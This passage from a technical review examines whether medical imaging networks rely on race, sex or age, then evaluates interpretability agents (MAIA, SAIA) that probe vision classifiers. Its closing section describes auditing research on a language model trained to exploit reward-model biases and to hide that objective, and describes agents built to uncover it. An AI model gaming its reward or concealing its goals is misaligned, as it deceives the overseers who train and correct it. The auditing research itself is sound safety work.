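A probe that subtracts the second unit from the first identifies the group every time. But both ill patients score 4 and both healthy patients score 0, so the group makes no difference to the diagnosis. If the activations in group 1 were (4, 2) and (2, 0) instead, the probe would still identify the group every time, but everyone in group 1 would score two points higher. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes the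 same argument with colours and shapes.

### Unequal errors and their possible causes

The concern about race grew partly because networks that diagnose disease make different errors for different groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained such networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the NIH. They measured underdiagnosis as the share of ill patients whom a network labels "no finding".

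Only the Boston data recorded race and insurance. In that data, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often more common still among patients who belonged to two of these groups. In the NIH data, underdiagnosis was instead most common among men and people over 80, though the over-80 group had only 37 test X-rays labelled "no finding".

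In the groups with more underdiagnosis, the networks labeled fewer healthy patients as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since noisy predictions would increase both kinds of error. But anything that lowers a group's disease scores produces the same pattern. Suppose healthy patients' scores are normally distributed around 0 and ill patients' scores around 1.6, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.84 flags 78% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. In a second group whose scores are all 0.3 lower, it flags 68% of the ill patients and 13% of the healthy ones. The AUC is 0.87 in both groups, because the shift doesn't change how the patients within a group rank.

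The network might lower the scores because it detects the group, or because the ill patients in that group are younger or have illnesses that are harder to see. The patients the networks underdiagnosed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

Glocker and colleagues therefore trained similar networks and drew new test sets from the Boston and Stanford data so that the race groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The table shows each rate before and after this correction.

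| Rate | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis, Boston | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Underdiagnosis, Stanford | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Effusions detected, Boston | 84% → 85% | 84% → 82% | 79% → 80% |
| Effusions detected, Stanford | 77% → 78% | 78% → 80% | 71% → 72% |

The difference in underdiagnosis almost disappeared, but the networks still missed more effusions in Black patients.

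These two papers can lead readers to opposite conclusions because they compare different patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compare the groups as they arrive at the hospital, which is the right comparison for measuring harm. Glocker and colleagues resample the patients so that the groups have similar ages and disease rates, which comes closer to testing whether race itself affects the network's predictions. But resampling can't repair wrong labels, as Glocker and colleagues acknowledge. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, some ill patients are labeled "no finding", and matching the groups on disease rates means matching them on biased labels.

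### A baseline that had never seen an X-ray

Glocker and colleagues also tested the probe itself, by applying it to networks that could not have learned any connection between race and disease. These are the AUCs for recognising each group in the Stanford data:

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
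| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was as easy to predict from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs as from those of the disease network. A successful probe is therefore very weak evidence that a disease network uses race. But this result doesn't show that the disease network ignores race, since a disease classifier built on the photograph network could also learn to depend on the race information in its features.

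Two further results are mildly reassuring. A network trained to predict disease, race and sex together recognised race much better than the probe had (by about 0.17 in AUC), but it detected disease no better. Disease, sex and race varied mostly along different directions in its activations, as in the first version of the two-unit example. The network trained only to predict disease showed no visible separation by race, although its effusion scores differed significantly between Black patients and the others. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but warn that their plots could miss a weak connection.

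The result was worse for a foundation model, a large network that other developers adapt to their own tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Along the three directions in its activations most connected with disease, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or race groups showed a significant difference, versus 4 of 12 for an ordinary disease network. Classifiers built on the foundation model also had larger performance gaps between groups, but the researchers did not test whether the differences in activations caused those gaps.

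### Making a network encode more or less

If a network relies on race, changing how strongly it encodes race should change its errors. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on Boston X-rays, varying the task, the demographic attribute, the training method, its settings and the random start. They measured how well a probe could read the attribute from each network and how much the rate of missed illness differed between groups.

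The two measures rose together. For underdiagnosis, the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. It was 0.71 for race in detecting effusions and 0.59 for sex in detecting pneumothorax. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, though they note that a network may encode an attribute without using it. A correlation across many networks is better evidence than a single probe, but something else could drive both measures. For example, some training settings may make a network more sensitive to everything in the image.

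Some of their training methods tried to remove demographic information from the activations, and others gave extra weight to the group with the worst results. In ordinary networks, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Both kinds of method could close this gap with little change in AUC, but only the first kind directly addresses the encoding of demographic information.

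Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, turned this idea into a test. They gave a disease network a second output that predicts age, and updated the shared layers $\theta$ with the combined gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}} + \lambda \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{age}} .$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them lose age information. The researchers trained 125 networks across 25 values of $\lambda$, then checked whether networks that encoded age more strongly also performed more unequally across age groups. The same test works for race. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more unequal performance.

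| Task and attribute | Rank correlation | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | Shortcut |
| Effusion and age, data with a stronger link | 0.67 | Shortcut |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | No shortcut |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | Shortcut |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | No shortcut |

The effusion networks show the difference between encoding age and relying on it. Among networks from which a probe could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after training on the data with the stronger link.

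The conclusion about acne is less certain. Its correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, though the two results fall on different sides of the usual significance threshold. The result for race and enlarged hearts is much stronger, and it comes from data that the researchers had not deliberately skewed. It is probably the best evidence that disease networks can rely on race in practice. However, the test requires training many new networks, so the engineer could not apply it to a finished network without suitable data.

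### Equal errors at one hospital but not at the next

Yang and colleagues also tested their Boston networks on X-rays from five other datasets. Networks with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but those with a small gap between groups in Boston did not reliably have a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98 and was negative in five.

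For example, a network trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women about equally there. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men.

A developer who can't test at other hospitals has to choose a network using local data. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute most weakly worked better than choosing the one with the smallest local gap. So a probe may still help developers choose between networks, even though it can't show that a network uses race. In Trafton's article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to evaluate outside models on their own patients.

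### Taking race out of the activations

A more direct approach is to delete race from the activations and see whether the diagnosis suffers. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, the researchers did this for 24 patient characteristics, ten findings and six foundation models. They predicted the activations $x$ from a characteristic with linear regression, subtracted the prediction $\hat{x}$, and trained a new classifier on what remained. The dependence on the characteristic is

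$$\text{AUC}(x) - \text{AUC}(x - \hat{x}) .$$

For a characteristic with two groups, this amounts to giving both groups the same average activations. In the two-unit example, it turns the activations of both ill patients into (1, 1) and those of both healthy patients into (−1, −1). The activations no longer differ between the groups and the diagnosis is still perfect, so the dependence is zero.

| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Dependence |
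|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended most on a characteristic that was harder for the probe to detect than sex or race. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the patient records explained 51% of the variation in dependence, and how well the probe could detect the characteristic explained very little more.

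The researchers retrained the classifier after each deletion, so these small drops show that a classifier can do without race, but not that the original one ignored it. The deletion was also only linear, and a small neural network could still recognise sex from the remaining activations with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. A diagnostic network with further layers could use that information too.

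Deleting race also barely changed the gap in AUC between the best and worst race groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their reports, had a gap of 0.059 between race groups even though its dependence on race was only 0.0013. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had reported larger gaps for a model of this type than for radiologists.

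Much of this AUC gap may be chance. The difference between the best and worst of four groups cannot be negative, and it is usually well above zero when some groups are small. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* measures this effect for 117 chest X-ray models. In Boston, the median gap between race groups was 0.060, and chance alone would produce about 0.046. None of the gaps was statistically significant, in Boston or at Stanford.

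The groups' error rates did differ at the shared decision threshold, as in the example with shifted scores. In Boston, the false-alarm rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the 117 models, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, it differed significantly in 54 models, by a median of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed illness.

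The differences were about the same size in networks trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each race group and in a network with random weights. What the networks had learned before the last layer therefore did not cause the differences. But the researchers trained the last layer on disease labels, and even random weights preserve some information about race, so the last layer could still have used it. Real differences between the patients could also shift the scores. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group without knowing the cause, though Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that thresholds for small groups would be unreliable.

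### Preparing the images differently

Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove information about race from the images before training. They cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs, masked everything outside the lungs, or evened out the local contrast. They trained diagnostic networks on X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from both Boston and Stanford.

| Preparation | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Disease AUC, Stanford | Gap in disease AUC between race groups, Stanford |
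|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Even contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

They recommend cropping to reduce racial shortcut learning, but the race AUC measures only encoding, and cropping did not lower it in Boston. The gaps don't track how strongly race is encoded either. Masking made race hardest to read at Stanford and left the largest gap, while evening out the contrast narrowed the gap without making race harder to read. Cropping may still be a sensible precaution, since it barely lowered disease AUC.

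### Networks that researchers pushed towards a shortcut

Researchers can also deliberately make networks rely on demographic information. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, first showed that networks can recognise sex and race in brain scans. They then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on data in which most patients with the disease were of one sex and most healthy people of the other, and tested them on data with the opposite pattern. Performance dropped, so the networks had used sex. It dropped less in a similar experiment with race, where there were too few scans of Black patients to create an equally strong imbalance. Like the planted hospital tags, these experiments show that networks can learn a shortcut when it helps predict the diagnosis in the training data, but not how often ordinary data contain such a shortcut.

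To find the brain regions involved, Achara and colleagues ranked the regions by their importance in attribution maps. They asked whether the regions that were more important in the biased network than in an unbiased one were also those that mattered more for recognising sex than for detecting disease. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.85 for sex, but only 0.32 and 0.08 for race. Both sides of the comparison subtract the unbiased network's ranking, so even three unrelated rankings would give a correlation of about 0.5. A permutation test that allows for the shared ranking supported three of the six results.

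OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, handles this better. It also ranks image regions for three networks: the audited network $T$, a network $S$ that predicts the sensitive attribute, and a disease network $B$ trained on balanced data. It then computes the partial correlation

$$\rho_{TS \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TS} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{TB}^2)(1 - \rho_{SB}^2)}} ,$$

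which measures the agreement between $T$ and $S$ that their shared similarity to $B$ can't explain. If $\rho_{TS}$ is 0.8 and the other two correlations are 0.6, the result is 0.69. If $\rho_{TS}$ is only 0.36, it is zero. Comparing networks on the same images also helps when attribution maps reflect the picture more than the network, as they did in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues.

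In one experiment, sex matched the presence of an effusion in all but 50 of 10,000 training X-rays. The partial correlation for a ResNet-50 was about 0.9, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions. The AUC of a probe for sex barely changed, from 0.92 for the network trained on the most skewed data to 0.91 for the one trained on balanced data.

The researchers then reduced the influence of the suspected regions. On photographs of faces, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst group from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, it raised accuracy only from 26% to 30%, and accuracy fell slightly for a second network design. The suspected regions were spread over most of the X-ray, so there was no single area to suppress.

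### A named attribute and an unnamed cue

The experiments that changed the training give the best evidence that networks rely on demographic information, specifically on race when detecting enlarged hearts, on age when detecting effusion, and on sex when trained on heavily skewed data. The probes show only that networks encode this information, and unequal error rates can have several causes.

Even the positive results identify an attribute of the patient without identifying the corresponding feature in the image. If the engineer suspects a hospital tag, she can cover it and see whether the grade changes. To run the same test for race, she would first need to know what in the X-ray indicates race, and neither the probes nor the OSCAR maps have identified that.

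A developer who doesn't know which cue a network uses may correct the wrong thing. Suppose a network treats the look of a bedside X-ray as a sign of effusion, and a hospital takes more bedside X-rays of White patients. The network's scores will be higher for White patients, and an auditor may conclude that it relies on race. The developer then retrains it on data in which effusions are equally common in every race group. Within each group, bedside patients are still more likely than others to have an effusion, so the network keeps using the bedside shortcut. Lotter found that separate thresholds for each X-ray view reduce the difference in underdiagnosis, which suggests that such indirect effects matter in practice.

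## Agents that propose and test hypotheses about vision models

An auditor who can't name the cue behind a prediction could use an investigator agent to look for it. The agent is a language model with tools that forms and tests hypotheses about another model, without needing a concept set written in advance. RadDiff used a language model to suggest differences between two sets of X-rays, but it did not check whether the classifier responded to them. An agent can check this by editing an image and running the classifier again, then use the new score to choose its next hypothesis.

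### From small functions to image classifiers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent of this kind and tested it on more than 2,000 small functions with known rules. One function returns the capital of a given country, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The agent picks an input such as "Japan", reads the output, and repeats this with new inputs until it can describe the rule.

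The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details, and a shortcut can be a local detail. An agent that tried only Japan, Mexico and France, for instance, would miss the exception for South America.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) extended the idea to vision models. Its agent, MAIA, uses the vision-language model GPT-4V to write short programs that call tools. One tool fetches the 15 ImageNet images that produce the strongest response, and others generate an image from a description or edit an existing one. MAIA can also have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments, which is meant to limit confirmation bias.

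The researchers tested MAIA on a network that classified four breeds of dog. In training, each breed mostly appeared against its own type of background. The network was 73.1% accurate on test images that changed the pairing. MAIA ran experiments on 50 units in the last layer and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A new classifier that used only these units was 83.7% accurate, compared with an average of 70.5% for 22 random units and 75.7% for 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. MAIA's experiments evidently revealed something about the shortcut, but the researchers had instructed it to check whether each unit was robust, which told it what kind of fault to look for.

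In a more open task, MAIA received the name of an ImageNet class and looked for settings in which a classifier gave that class a low probability. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this experiment exploratory and say that it found only broad categories of failure. MAIA still needed a person to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from very few images. Its editing tool sometimes removed the wrong object or failed to remove the right one. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA's failure to find a problem is not evidence that none exists.

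### A teddy bear in a classroom

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, tried to stop an agent from settling on an explanation too early. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has to test its conclusion on new images. It works as follows:

1. SAIA fetches the real images that the detector scores highest and summarises what they have in common.
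2. It writes several hypotheses about what raises or lowers the score.
3. It generates or edits images to test them, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and reads the new scores.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a conclusion.
5. A separate language model describes ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten that should score low. All 20 contain the object, but only the first ten have the suspected attribute. An image generator draws them, and the detector scores them.
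6. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores and starts again with new hypotheses.

The researchers allowed up to ten rounds, but most runs ended after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy-bear detector relied on educational settings. On the poster by Li and colleagues, three of the pictures with such a setting scored 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, and three without one scored 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44. One classroom bear thus scored lower than all three bears outside classrooms. SAIA compared the images and found that bears scored highest when a child was playing with them and only moderately in classrooms without people. Its next hypotheses were about interaction with a child.

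The benchmark for SAIA includes a teddy-bear detector that depends on a young person being in the picture. If this was the detector in the example, the revised explanation was nearly correct, and the first explanation was a natural mistake because classrooms usually contain children.

A mistake like this can pass the test in step 5. Suppose the detector scores a bear 0.8 with a child and 0.4 without one, and the generator draws a child in nine of the ten classroom pictures and in two of the ten others. The average scores are then 0.76 and 0.48. The correct explanation would give 0.8 and 0.4, but the agent has no evidence that a larger gap is possible. Whether it continues depends on the threshold, which Li and colleagues set empirically.

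### Detectors with a built-in dependency

To measure how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors with known dependencies across 18 kinds. This table groups the 131 detectors they list, one more than the stated total.

| Dependency | Example | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Car in a city | 33 |
| Sex or age of a person, following a stereotype | Apron worn by a woman | 30 |
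| Sex or age of a person, reversing the stereotype | Apron worn by a man | 30 |
| Colour | Red bus | 25 |
| State of the object | Vase with flowers | 7 |
| Material | Wooden bench | 6 |

The researchers did not train these detectors on skewed data. Each one combines an ordinary object detector, which gives image $x$ the score $O(x)$, with a second model that checks for the attribute. For most attributes, the second model compares the image with a phrase such as "a red bus". For sex and age, it is a face classifier. The final score is

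$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is absent,} \\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present,} \\ (1 - \alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present.} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the dependency, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text says that the detector multiplies the score by $\alpha$ when the attribute is missing, and that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependency. These two statements conflict, because multiplying a score by 0.9 barely changes it. An appendix says that $\alpha = 1$ means no discount, but also that accuracy collapses when $\alpha$ rises above 0.5. The formula above, with $1 - \alpha$, comes from the poster. It fits the experiments, in which 0.9 is the strong setting and 0.5 the weak one.

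Suppose a bird detector depends on a beach, and the ordinary detector gives a bird in a forest a score of 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the final score is 0.08, no higher than a picture without a bird might get. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 0.40. Even the weak setting halves the score, so the benchmark doesn't show whether SAIA can find subtle shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with planted artifacts had the same limitation.

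### How much the extra rounds help

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. One describes the highest-scoring images without doing any experiments. Another works like MAIA, with the same tools and language model as SAIA, but stops at its first conclusion. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the best explanation.

Their main measure is the predictiveness score. As in step 5, a language model uses the explanation to describe ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for image $i$ (high or low) and $y_i$ is the detector's actual response, the score is

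$$P = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i\right].$$

SAIA's predictiveness rose with further rounds and exceeded that of all three alternatives at both strengths. However, SAIA uses nearly the same test to decide whether to stop, so some improvement was to be expected. The comparison with the ten independent agents is fairer because the researchers also chose the best of those agents by predictiveness.

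In another test, GPT-4 chose which of two explanations was closer in meaning to the true dependency. It chose SAIA's explanation 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This measure depends less on SAIA's stopping rule, and it suggests that the extra rounds help, but not by much.

The benefit was clearer when a detector required two attributes at once, such as a bench being both wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes for four of five such detectors, while the MAIA-style agent did so for none.

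SAIA did much worse when either of two attributes was enough to trigger the detector. It found both attributes for one of five detectors, one attribute for another, and neither for the remaining three. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it has found one attribute, but this can explain only one of the four failures. Each attribute may also mask the other's effect. If a detector responds to either wooden benches or benches on a beach, and a wooden bench stands on a beach, changing its material or moving it to a city leaves the score the same. An agent that edits one attribute at a time would find no effect from either. Gichoya and colleagues had a similar problem with race in chest X-rays, where a model could still predict race from the rest of the image whichever part they removed.

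### Teachers, scientists and pedestrians

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, which they describe as trained for autonomous driving. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also concluded that YOLOv8 favours cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees, and pedestrians walking side-on at a crossing.

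They checked these conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table gives the average scores. (CLIP's scores measure similarity to a phrase and aren't comparable with YOLOv8's.)

| Model and object | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
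| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All the differences were in the predicted direction. For a fifth object, a wine glass recognised by CLIP, the difference on real photographs was only 0.01.

Oddly, the viewing angle of cyclists made little difference in generated pictures but a large one in real photographs. The real photographs may also differ in some other way, such as how much of the cyclist is visible or how far away they are. Photographs of pedestrians at crossings could likewise differ from others in more than the crossing. The researchers could test whether the crossings matter by editing them out, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tags on horse photographs.

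Some of these may also not be shortcuts. Teachers have no distinctive appearance, so a classroom is reasonable evidence that someone in a picture is a teacher. But a crossing is a bad basis for detecting pedestrians, because a car must also detect people who cross elsewhere. SAIA does not distinguish reasonable cues from shortcuts, and Li and colleagues leave that judgment to the model's users.

### Where the hypotheses come from

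SAIA has no fixed list of concepts, but its instructions mention four categories of bias: contextual, demographic, technical (such as lighting, angle and image quality) and spurious. They also include two sample answers, which describe preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on a beach. About 90% of the benchmark's detectors depend on a colour, a setting, or a person's sex or age. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether SAIA can identify which familiar kind of dependency a detector has, and provides little evidence about whether it can find unfamiliar kinds.

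Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model has priors that may narrow its hypotheses and cause confirmation bias. SAIA's explanations were less predictive for detectors that reversed a stereotype, such as a suit detector that favours women, though the explanations improved with more rounds.

The image generator could also cause some of this. When asked for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man. In one test, the researchers gave SAIA a tie detector that depended on a man being present, and varied how often its requests for "a person" were changed to "a man". SAIA always found the dependency, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew more men. If nearly every picture shows a man, the agent gets little evidence that the person's sex matters.

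Work on image generators shows how narrow a language model's suggestions can be. *MineTheGap* (2025) examined OpenBias, a system in which a language model proposes possible biases for each prompt. OpenBias produced only 19 different bias names for 200 prompts. For a prompt describing a hedgehog in a rattan basket, it suggested animal type and basket material, then discarded both because the prompt already specified them.

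*CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) looks for biases in a classifier using only a written description of its task, without labelled data. This is convenient for someone who has just downloaded a model, but a description of arthritis grading would not mention a tag that appears in one hospital's images.

SAIA has an advantage here because it begins with real images. If the engineer replaced the ImageNet photographs with her own X-rays, many of the X-rays that scored highest for severe arthritis would carry the tag, and a model that summarises images might include the tag in its summary. This is probably the agent's best chance of finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

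### Cues that an agent can't describe or draw

That chance depends on whether the language model can put the cue into words. If the highest-scoring X-rays share a faint texture or an unusual distribution of grey shades, the summary will probably describe knees rather than this cue. SAIA would then have no hypothesis about the cue to test, because it passes every idea to its image tools as text.

The benchmark can't reveal this weakness because every correct answer already had a name. Li and colleagues built most of the dependencies using short phrases and the rest using a face classifier's categories.

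Naming a cue may not be enough to test it. A language model could easily suggest that a diagnostic network uses race, but it could not specify which signs of race an image tool should change. The generators in DeGrave et al. and Lang et al. need no such instructions because they were trained on the medical images themselves.

Shortcuts that involve the whole image can be hard to find or test, even when they have simple names. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests suspected shortcuts by editing photographs, and notes that inpainting, which redraws part of an image, can't be used to test hypotheses about lighting, weather or digital manipulation. In one of its datasets, the shortcut was the location, but the method kept four hypotheses and none of them mentioned it.

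SAIA's final test may not reveal a cue that SAIA missed. Suppose the engineer's network gives slightly higher grades to large knees and much higher grades to X-rays with the tag. SAIA hypothesizes that knee size affects the grade and requests pictures of large and small knees. The tag can't affect the comparison because none of the pictures has one. If the scores separate well enough, SAIA reports knee size and stops without testing the tag.

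Stronger models should help with some of these problems. SAIA uses a language model from 2024, and *BiasEdit* (2026), which detects and edits biases in training images, reports better results with stronger vision-language and editing models. A stronger model could describe more of what is in an X-ray and draw it more accurately, but it would still need a description to work from.

Other researchers have changed how an agent searches. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains an agent to ask questions that a particular model gets wrong. A second model checks the answers, and its verdicts determine the reward. The agent can find weaknesses it would not have guessed, though it may miss errors that the checking model also makes. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* takes candidate features from a language model's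 activations and selects them partly for semantic coherence. This could exclude a component that mixes several features, like the one that Vitry and colleagues' method labelled "hair".

### False alarms and lucky guesses

Every detector in SAIA's benchmark has a dependency, and SAIA is instructed to find one, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report a shortcut in a model that has none. The risk of a false report grows with the number of hypotheses tested, because some will pass by chance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) correct for multiple testing when they look for biases in language models. SAIA only checks whether the average scores are far enough apart.

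An agent can also give a correct explanation that doesn't come from its experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain what the components of several language models do, and compared its explanations with published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a language model that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. When asked directly, the agent's language model could list the components of one of the published mechanisms from memory.

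SAIA could not have memorised a new benchmark, but it could have guessed that an apron detector favours women. The reversed stereotypes are a partial check, because guessing from the usual stereotype would give the wrong answer there. Haklay and colleagues ran a stricter check by mixing the experimental results with shuffled values. Their agent's accuracy fell substantially once most of each result was noise, so it was not working from memory alone. The same test on SAIA would show how much its conclusions depend on the detector's scores.

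Scores for explanations can be misleading too. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports scores of 82% for an agent that explained features of a language model, 84% for a simpler automated method and 58% for human experts. The experts may have been worse at the task, or the score may measure something other than the quality of the explanation. SAIA's benchmark is better in this respect because Li and colleagues could score the true description of each dependency and use it as an upper limit.

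The most informative test of false alarms used models that don't take images as input. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke from 25 clinical variables. They also made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times, with access only to their predictions and without being told about the planted flaws.

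GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in a model's predictions. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

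These models take labelled variables such as age and blood pressure as inputs, so the agent had a name for everything it could change. With an X-ray, the agent has only pixels and must work out which patterns in them are worth testing.

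## Auditing language models with implanted hidden behaviors

An investigator agent can test a language model more directly than it can test an X-ray classifier, because it can write whatever input text it needs. Knowing what to write is hard, though. A model may misbehave only when a user mentions a particular employer or asks for code in a particular programming language, and an auditor who never brings up that subject will miss the behavior.

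To measure how well auditors find faults that nobody has described to them, researchers train a fault into a model and give the model to people who don't know what the fault is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The fault they chose resembles a shortcut. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. If the reward model prefers recipes that contain chocolate, chocolate predicts a high score without making the recipe better. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 invented biases of this kind, and then trained it not to reveal that it was exploiting them.

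Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger test. The three successful teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and their techniques included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts and using sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model.

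A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a constant $b$ plus a few directions $d_i$ from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where almost all of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given piece of text. It learns these directions, called features, without labels, so nobody has to name them in advance. As with the components of image classifiers, someone must then work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the passages where it is strongest.

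### An agent plays the same game

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same task to a software agent called the investigator. It can chat with the model, search its training data and look at its features. In one run, the features suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by questioning the model.

The investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, a weakness that SAIA's extra rounds of testing were meant to correct. Anthropic instead ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

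That is a big improvement, but smaller than one might expect. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time ($1 - 0.87^4$), and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. Either the investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or correct answers were often overlooked among the wrong ones. The success rates may also overstate how well the agent would do on a new model, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

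The features and the search of the training data were key to winning. An outside auditor often has access to neither.

Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for a behavior a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. Like TCAV, this agent can only test for something a person has already named. A third agent looks for unspecified problems by holding hundreds of conversations with a model. It found seven of ten implanted behaviors, but it produces many suspicious transcripts that a person has to read.

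### Fourteen behaviors in 56 models

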